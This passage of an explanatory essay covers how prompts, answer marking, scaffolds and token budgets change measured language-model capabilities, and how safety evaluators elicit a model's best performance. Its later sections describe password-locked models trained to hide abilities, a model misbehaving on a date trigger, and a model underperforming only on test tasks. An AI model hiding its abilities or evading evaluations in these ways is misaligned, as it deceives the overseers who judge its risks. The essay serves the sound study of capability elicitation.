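| AQuA | 22.4 → 22.4 | 33.5 → 31.9 | +11.1 | +11.1 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 → 58.7 | 62.1 → 63.7 | +3.3 | +4.9 |
| SingleEq | 74.6 → 78.7 | 78.0 → 78.7 | +3.4 | 0.0 |
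| AddSub | 72.2 → 77.0 | 69.6 → 74.7 | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| Coin flip | 12.8 → 53.8 | 91.4 → 87.8 | +78.6 | +37.6 |
| Shuffled Objects | 31.3 → 29.7 | 52.4 → 52.9 | +21.1 | +21.6 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 → 33.6 | 67.5 → 61.8 | +18.2 | +18.2 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 → 54.3 | 54.8 → 52.3 | +42.1 | +0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 72.6 | 64.6 → 64.0 | −4.2 | −8.0 |

The better phrases remove the gain on StrategyQA and halve the gain on coin flips, but the gains on MultiArith, GSM8K, Shuffled Objects and Date Understanding hardly change. The gain on AQuA also remains, but AQuA has only 254 questions, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. The researchers used only one phrase for the last-letter task, which isn't in the table.

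The coin-flip score of 12.8% is probably so far below guessing because the marking program looks for the first "yes" or "no" in each response, and most responses contained neither. If the rest were right half the time, only about a quarter of the responses contained either word. The model could instead have been wrong nearly every time, but then reversing its answers would give 87%, which is hard to believe of a model that couldn't do the task.

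Changing the phrase moved the direct scores by up to 42 points but never moved a chain-of-thought score by more than 6. A finished chain has usually stated the answer already, so the phrase only has to get the model to repeat it. A badly chosen phrase therefore mostly lowers the direct scores, which exaggerates the benefit of chain of thought. The plain phrase isn't always better, since it lowered the direct score on Date Understanding by 16 points.

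### Formats and paraphrases

Even punctuation can change a score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details that shouldn't affect a prompt's meaning, such as the capitalization of a label like "Passage", the symbol after it, or whether the options appear as (A) or [A]. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and recorded the spread, which is the difference between the best and worst scores.

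The median spread in accuracy between prompt formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning didn't eliminate this sensitivity to format. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats.

The prompt format can also change which of two models looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least two points in another format. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

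In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for tasks from two benchmarks, checked the paraphrases by hand and kept about 200 for each task. In one comparison, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Since the effect depended on the model, neither wording is simply clearer.

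The model T0pp ranked first out of 11 on one BIG-Bench Hard task with one wording of the prompt and ninth with another. Mizrahi and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme example, showing the two paraphrases that produced the least similar rankings. Across the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the rankings agreed moderately well. They agreed much less on the other benchmark, LMENTRY, which consists of simple language tasks.

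### How much of this comes from the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. A common scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and counts the highest as its answer, without the model writing anything. Hua and colleagues also let the models write their answers and had another language model judge whether each one matched the correct answer.

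On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the first method. With the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Guessing on four-option questions would also score about 25%, so an evaluator who used the wrong template could have concluded that Gemma-2 could not answer science questions.

Some of the improvement could come from written steps rather than the change in marking, however. A model that writes its answer may explain itself first, and on GPQA the judge is instructed to ignore explanations. The results on MATH isolate the effect of marking better because the models wrote their answers under both methods. There, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave almost the same ranking of models across templates as the judge did.

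Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt wording than people had thought, which seems right for average accuracy but not for individual questions. When people marked a sample of Gemma-2's answers to GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the rest, Gemma-2 was right with some wordings and wrong with others, and the changes largely cancelled out in the average. For GPT-4.1-mini on MATH, 68% of the questions got the same verdict under every template.

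### Are newer models less sensitive?

The newest models in that study, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came out in early 2025, and evidence about later ones is thinner. A review, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), argues that newer models may not need carefully written examples, but their behaviour can still depend on the requested output format, the available tools or the way a conversation divides into turns. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) notes that models with room for hundreds of examples in the prompt become much less sensitive to the order of those examples.

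Papers also still cite older results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats prompt sensitivity as well documented, but one of the gaps it cites, 45 points between the best and worst prompts, was measured on Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

Repeating a single prompt doesn't show how much a model's answer depends on the wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models choose and rank 20 genes from a set of borderline candidates. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they were given the same prompt, but a very different list after a small change in wording. The second list wasn't necessarily worse, since a ranking of borderline cases may have no single correct answer. But a scientist who ran one of these models ten times on one prompt would have wrongly taken the matching lists as evidence that its choice of genes was stable.

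Recent models can still fail completely with one prompt and succeed with another. Qwen3.5-397B's direct score on four-digit multiplication rose from zero to 90.6% once the prompt contained examples, a larger change than any in Kojima and colleagues' table of phrases.

### What a failure shows

A model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of fair conditions. A single prompt can establish this but can't refute it, as Gwern pointed out in 2020.

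A failure is still some evidence that a model lacks a skill. Suppose that a model with the skill would show it with half of all sensible prompts, and that an evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have the skill or lack it. After one failure, the probability that the model has the skill falls from 50% to 33%. After failures with five unrelated prompts, it falls to 3%.

Prompts are seldom unrelated. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% and 22.7% with the two direct phrases, 33.7% with two solved examples and 33.8% with eight. All four prompts asked for the answer without any working. An evaluator who tried fifty more prompts like these would have wrongly become very confident that the model couldn't solve most of the problems. The fifty failures would have been good evidence of how the model did when answering directly, but almost none of how well it could do when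 it wrote out its working.

An evaluator therefore learns more from ten prompts of different kinds than from a hundred paraphrases of one prompt. But nobody can be sure of having thought of every kind, and in 2021 few evaluators thought of asking models to write out their reasoning steps.

### When a success misleads

A model's success on a task shows an ability only if the conditions were fair. A prompt can make them unfair by giving the answer away, as in Harding and Sharadin's example of a model told to output 57. This is more of a concern with solved examples, or with a user who keeps prompting until the right answer appears, than with a fixed phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

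A model can also succeed by doing something other than the task. Harding and Sharadin's vase expert might have memorized which test vases were forgeries, or he might pick out the most battered ones, which happen to be the forgeries. They give a real case of each. GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, so its score on them was poor evidence that it could reason about causes. An older model, BERT, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as checking whether the sentences shared enough words. Its score dropped on examples where those rules give the wrong answer.

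They do accept that some shortcuts count as abilities, though. An expert who had memorized every Ming vase in existence could fairly claim to detect forgeries. Likewise, a model that has memorized its answers can have a limited ability in a setting with no new questions.

Choosing the best of many prompts creates a different problem, because it can produce a high score without any hint or memorization. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each on 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every one of them. Chance moves each score by about 5 points in either direction. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

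$$0.5 + 1.87\,\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.59$$

The evaluator would then report an accuracy of about 59% and credit the best prompt with a 9-point improvement that doesn't exist. Testing each prompt on 1,000 questions would bring the expected best score down to 53%. With fewer questions, the evaluator could instead choose the prompt on one set and report its score on another, where it would average 50%. Evaluators usually give every prompt the same questions, though, so the scores partly rise and fall together and the best one stands out less.

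The same effect makes a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In this example the worst prompt would score about 41%, so the evaluator would find a gap of 18 or 19 points between equally good wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions, so chance must account for some of the variation they found, though their statistical tests rule it out as the whole explanation for most tasks. Sclar and colleagues used up to 1,000 questions per task. With that many, ten equally good formats could differ by up to about 5 points by chance, which makes their median spread of 7.5 points less alarming but can't explain spreads of 70.

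Kojima and colleagues compared their phrases on the same problems they used for their headline result of 78.7%, so choosing the best phrase could have inflated that figure a little. If nine phrases were equally good, picking the top scorer on 600 problems would add 2 to 3 points. That is enough to explain why "Let's think step by step" beat "First,", but far too little to explain its lead of more than 50 points over direct answering.

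### What it is to have a capability

The idea that a failure may not reflect a lack of ability is older than language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance as a system's observable behaviour when using it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machine learning and asked when a machine's strange mistakes reveal a missing capacity and when they are superficial.

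A model can fail a test of a skill it has, partly because tests usually demand more than the skill they are meant to measure. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that these extra demands can hide what a language model can do. The coin-flip test, for instance, requires a model to keep track of a coin and also to reply "yes" or "no". A model that tracked the coin correctly but replied "The coin is still heads up" would fail the second requirement.

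Competence is harder to test than performance because nobody can observe it directly. Harding and Sharadin therefore look for a definition that an evaluator could apply. They start with what they take to be the working assumption of most researchers, that a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably does it. They reject this definition because it would credit the man who had memorized the vases. Their own version adds a requirement that the model be "trying" to do the task, in their technical sense, and it leads to a procedure:

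1. Choose a way to measure the task and write many questions.
2. Put the questions to the model under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Discard every output that wasn't aimed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, such as whether the answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording.
4. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain. Otherwise, conclude that it doesn't.

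The third step could have prevented some of the mistakes above by discarding the answers that followed an instruction to be wrong, and probably many of the coin-flip responses that never reached a yes or no. But discarding outputs can inflate a score. Suppose a model seriously attempts only 20 of 100 questions, because the others are too hard, and gets 18 right. It succeeds 90% of the time when it tries, but only 18% of the time overall. Harding and Sharadin recognize this risk and advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

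*The Master Key Hypothesis* starts from average behaviour instead. By its definition, a model has a capability if its expected score, over a range of questions q and a range of prompts p, stays well above some baseline τ and survives small changes in wording:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\,[\,m(q, p)\,] \ge \tau$$

Here m is the score on one question with one prompt. This definition is useful for learning what ordinary users will get from a model, while Harding and Sharadin's is useful for learning what the model could do with skilled prompting. The choice of definition can change which model looks better. On LMENTRY, Mizrahi and colleagues found that models based on LLaMA did about as well as those based on T5 when each had its best instruction, but did worse on average across all the instructions.

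### Applying the definitions to 2022

With the trigger phrase, text-davinci-002 solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems. If that is reliable enough, the model counts as able to solve problems of this kind under both the simple definition and Harding and Sharadin's. Its failures with other prompts don't change this, because both definitions require reliable success under only one set of conditions.

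The GSM8K result is less clear. A model can hardly guess the answers to these problems, so a score of 40.7% isn't luck, but it isn't reliable success either. Neither definition specifies a minimum score. Harding and Sharadin make the threshold depend on the capability, and note that for a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, even occasional success may be a concern. Describing which GSM8K problems the model could solve would be more informative than arguing over whether 40.7% amounts to "can".

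In 2021, an evaluator following their procedure could have written many questions, tried several direct prompts, discarded the stray outputs and wrongly concluded in the fourth step that GPT-3 lacked the skill. The definition covers *any* conditions in which the model would succeed, but the procedure covers only those the evaluator tries. A negative result should therefore be much more tentative than a positive one, and the procedure as written doesn't reflect this. The fourth step also selects the most favourable conditions, so it needs fresh questions to avoid the 59% problem.

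The averaging definition depends even more on the choice of prompts. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 averages 67% with the nine phrases that encourage reasoning, 45% with all 16 phrases, and 20% with the two direct phrases. If the baseline were 50%, the model would count as having the capability only under the first average. It is also unclear whether cutting "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" is a small change in wording. If it is, the 21-point drop suggests that the capability isn't robust.

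The distinction between competence and performance fits the vase expert better than it fits the 2022 results. Better lighting only lets him use knowledge he already has, whereas written steps contribute to the computation by storing results that the network then reads. The distinction still applies if competence means knowing what to do next, given the problem and the steps so far, but not if it means an ability to produce the answer inside the network, which the steps merely reveal. The 2022 scores alone can't show which of these text-davinci-002 had.

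These definitions distinguish what a model can do in one pass from what it can do with written steps only if the evaluator makes working without written steps part of the task. "Solve this problem" and "solve this problem without writing anything down" are different tasks, and a model may be able to do the first but not the second. Harding and Sharadin also suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test may reasonably count as part of the model. By that rule, a chain of thought was a test condition for GPT-3, but it is part of a reasoning model that writes one every time.

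## How evaluators look for the best a model can do

Evaluators who test a model for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, need to estimate the best it can do. An attacker will keep the one prompt that works, so the model's average performance on ordinary prompts is too low an estimate. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that missing an ability could lead to "catastrophic deployment decisions". METR (2024) adds in its elicitation guidelines that a thief who steals a model's weights can train it further, that users of a popular model may try many different approaches, and that a developer may have adjusted a model to fail the tasks in a test.

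Chain-of-thought prompting is a standard example of a technique that can reveal abilities a naive test misses. Greenblatt and colleagues cite the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues as evidence that simple prompts don't reliably show a model's best performance. METR includes the chance to reason in writing among the minimum conditions for a test. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute tells its researchers to try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought.

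### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets on a test and the score it would get with the best methods available. An evaluator who asked PaLM for direct answers to GSM8K would have recorded 17.9%. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score to 56.9%, so the gap was at least 39 points. Taking the most common answer from 40 chains raised it to 74.4%, so the gap was at least 56 points. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because someone may later find a better method.

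METR (2024) measured part of the gap for agents built on GPT-4. In an agent, a program called a scaffold or harness runs the model in a loop so that it can use tools and see the results. The base model solved 5% of 195 tasks, which included building a small web server. The version that OpenAI had trained further by June 2023 solved 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, though the gain wasn't statistically significant.

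METR takes this as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to find once a developer has trained a model well as an agent. The first gain is probably an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. METR also included some groups of tasks only after an agent had solved at least one of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents.

An older review, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), tried to put such gains on a common scale by estimating how much more training computation would have raised the score by the same amount. If a prompting method lifts a model to the score it would have reached with five times the training computation, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. The review covered tool use, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers,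 and ways of generating training data. Most of the methods had gains above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and each gain applies to particular benchmarks, so multiplying the gains together would be a mistake. Even so, AISI's protocol cites a range of five to twenty times. Reasoning models already have some of these methods built in, so adding them again should help less.

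### What evaluators do now

AISI's list of techniques includes encouraging a model to break a task down, giving it tools such as a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize one another. The protocol also calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a record of failed attempts, so that other researchers don't repeat them.

METR's guidelines focus on what to do when an agent fails. A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that works on nearly every task, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. A *real* failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult concept, has no obvious fix. A *tradeoff* has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, having an agent check every step reduces mistakes but may make it run out of tokens. Evaluators look for fixes on a set of practice tasks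 and then run a separate test set. On the test set, they may still fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes, but they leave real failures unfixed and count them as failures.

These categories are harder to apply to an unfamiliar problem. METR's March 2024 guidelines count difficulty with mental arithmetic as a real failure when the arithmetic is unavoidable. In 2021 an evaluator would probably have counted GPT-3's wrong sums as real failures, although asking for written steps would have fixed many of them. METR acknowledges that its method will underestimate a model if evaluators misclassify failures like this. It also describes the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

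Token budgets have become more important as agents have taken on longer tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, a technique called compaction. It could also submit up to 999 answers. The study also included two sets of cybersecurity tasks. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss part of the progress between generations.

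In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. This feedback helped most on a software benchmark and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Whether a test should include feedback depends on how the model will be used. A hacker finds out at once if an attack has worked, but someone who asks an expert-level question usually can't tell whether the answer is right, so a score obtained with feedback may overstate what that person would get.

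*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends allowing a model many attempts when they are relevant to the threat, as in coding, and otherwise using a weaker method such as voting. It also recommends training the model further on similar tasks where possible. METR's guidelines call for at least basic training in following instructions and using tools.

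Evaluators disagree about how much the scaffold matters. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), two commercial coding scaffolds did no better than METR's own simple ones. When METR resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with the simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples. Raising the token budget from 8 million to 32 million also made little difference. By contrast, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds on questions that require browsing and reading files, and on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst.

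Part of Starace's gap may have other causes. The simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two. The 28-point gap also excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to save money, so scaffolds that made a model write a plan may have supplied steps it would have written itself with that mode on. METR's result suggests that a reasonable scaffold is often enough for software tasks, but the choice of scaffold can still matter. In METR's 2024 tests, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest agent with the same model.

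Because some of the gap always remains, evaluators add a safety margin. If an agent scores 30% and similar efforts have added 8 points in the past, a cautious evaluator would plan for at least 38%. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the trend in time horizons six months ahead and judged that, if the trend held, further development would pose low risk from the threats it considered. That judgement also relied on OpenAI's own assertions about elicitation, so the margin is reliable only if those assertions are accurate.

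### Hiding an ability on purpose

Evaluators rarely know how much hidden ability a model has, so they usually can't tell how much of it a method has found. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password is the target for anyone trying to bring out the ability without the password.

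They hid the models' ability to write code, solve mathematics problems with a chain of thought, explain errors in code, and answer MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good solutions, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer provides so little information. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked the others too, even when each kind had its own password.

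Fine-tuning was less successful in several cases:

- **Poor examples.** Solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left the locked model far below its score with the password, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude.
- **Examples the model couldn't imitate well.** On explaining errors in code, even good reference answers left a large gap.
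- **Rewards without examples.** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on code and on explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's imitation of its weak counterpart was so bad that it seldom produced a correct solution to reward.
- **Unrelated tasks.** Training on a subject outside the locked ones did little to unlock them.

The study provides much less evidence about prompting. An ordinary prompt recovered little of the models' hidden ability because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained them that way. On MMLU, they trained the models to do badly even when the prompt included a correct example. But they made no special effort to make the locks resist cleverer prompts, so they consider these models unsuitable for evaluating prompting methods. Hofstätter and colleagues have since developed another way to train models with hidden abilities, which researchers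 can use to compare elicitation techniques.

A locked ability may also be easier to recover than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained a model to do the task especially well, then trained the locked model to imitate that model, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a simpler experiment, models trained from the start to hide an ability took two to four times as many examples to unlock. The results are good evidence that light training can undo a fairly simple lock, but weaker evidence that it would find an ability nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

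### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the set-up can matter for a current model. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so 60% doesn't mean that it won 60% of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for two harnesses:

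| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The standard harness measures how well a model does under minimal conditions that are the same for every company's models, and in it Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter measures how well Astra does with the memory its developer designed for it. It uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and compact long conversations. The best scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both, the difference is 36 points.

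The change resembles the one from direct answering to a chain of thought, because Astra can build on earlier reasoning instead of redoing it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Retained reasoning may not be the whole explanation, though, because Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little private reasoning to keep.

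An evaluator who wants an upper estimate should use 99.9%, since anyone with access to OpenAI's interface can turn these features on. For a comparison between companies, 62.7% is fairer. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

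Many published evaluations omit the details that would reveal a mismatch like this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Only 21.2% of the full papers that evaluated reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off.

### Does the test measure the model or the tester?

A tester who works hard enough may end up measuring their own skill rather than the model's, or teaching the model the task. Greenblatt and colleagues deal with the simplest case by requiring a "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't supply the ability being tested. A prompt that asks a model to act as a professional translator meets this requirement, but one that contains a French–English dictionary doesn't.

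When evaluators train a model on a task, it is harder to tell whether they have revealed an ability or taught it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers a test of whether a model could behave well under examination and then misbehave when it sees the date 2024. Even GPT-2 could probably learn to do this if trained on it directly, so success after such training would show little about what the model could do before. Evaluators can make the training tasks less like the test tasks, but then a model that deliberately underperforms only on the test tasks may escape notice. METR's separate practice and test sets help detect a narrower problem. If an agent scores much higher on the practice set than on the test set, the evaluators may have fitted it to the practice tasks.

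It may not matter for estimating risk whether the tester brought out an ability or taught it. If an attacker could do the same training for the same money, the model is just as dangerous. The distinction does matter when the tester has resources that attackers lack, or when someone claims that the ability was latent. The password experiments avoid the difficulty of telling the two apart because Greenblatt and colleagues knew that the ability was there, and a single solved problem can hardly teach a model to program.

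Redwood Research also accepts that a test's result can depend on the tester's effort. When a team of testers stands in for human attackers, the team needs to be at least as capable as those attackers. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than a lone terrorist, but probably less capable than everyone who might work on an openly released model combined. The score measures what a team of that size can get from the model.

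### When to stop looking

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators must keep working on the practice tasks until they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after the five most important. They must then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR designed this process for a small team working for about a month, and it acknowledges that another team trying 100 strategies might still find a large improvement.

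McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting the score against the amount of computation. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has measured only part of what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence that the test has reached the model's limit, but they warn that it may reflect a time limit or a cap on the number of turns. A score can also level off under one kind of change and still rise under another. Adding more examples that gave only the answers barely changed text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith, but including the reasoning steps in the examples nearly tripled it.

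An agent's attempts to give up can be an easier signal to collect. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied agents that look for ways to exploit software flaws. After an agent's first burst of attempts to stop, it made no further progress before its context was next compacted in 96.1% of cases for a DeepSeek model and 99.6% for a MiMo model. Progress may be rare at any point on such hard tasks, so the signal is useful only if progress is even rarer after a burst. The result also covers only the period before the next compaction, so it is a reason to refresh the agent's context rather than end the test.

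Testers can also stop searching once they have matched the resources of the attackers they are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy with this rule and scores it 75%, partly because the policy leaves the assumed resources unspecified. The rule is better for estimating risk than METR's list of failures, because it ties the search to a threat. But resources are a poor predictor of who will find a new method, since the AI Dungeon players found one with far fewer resources than OpenAI had.

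Under any of these rules, evaluators can stop searching before anyone has thought of the most effective method. METR therefore suggests checking the evaluators' declaration afterwards, by asking another team to beat their score and by comparing their forecast with how well agents built on the model later perform.
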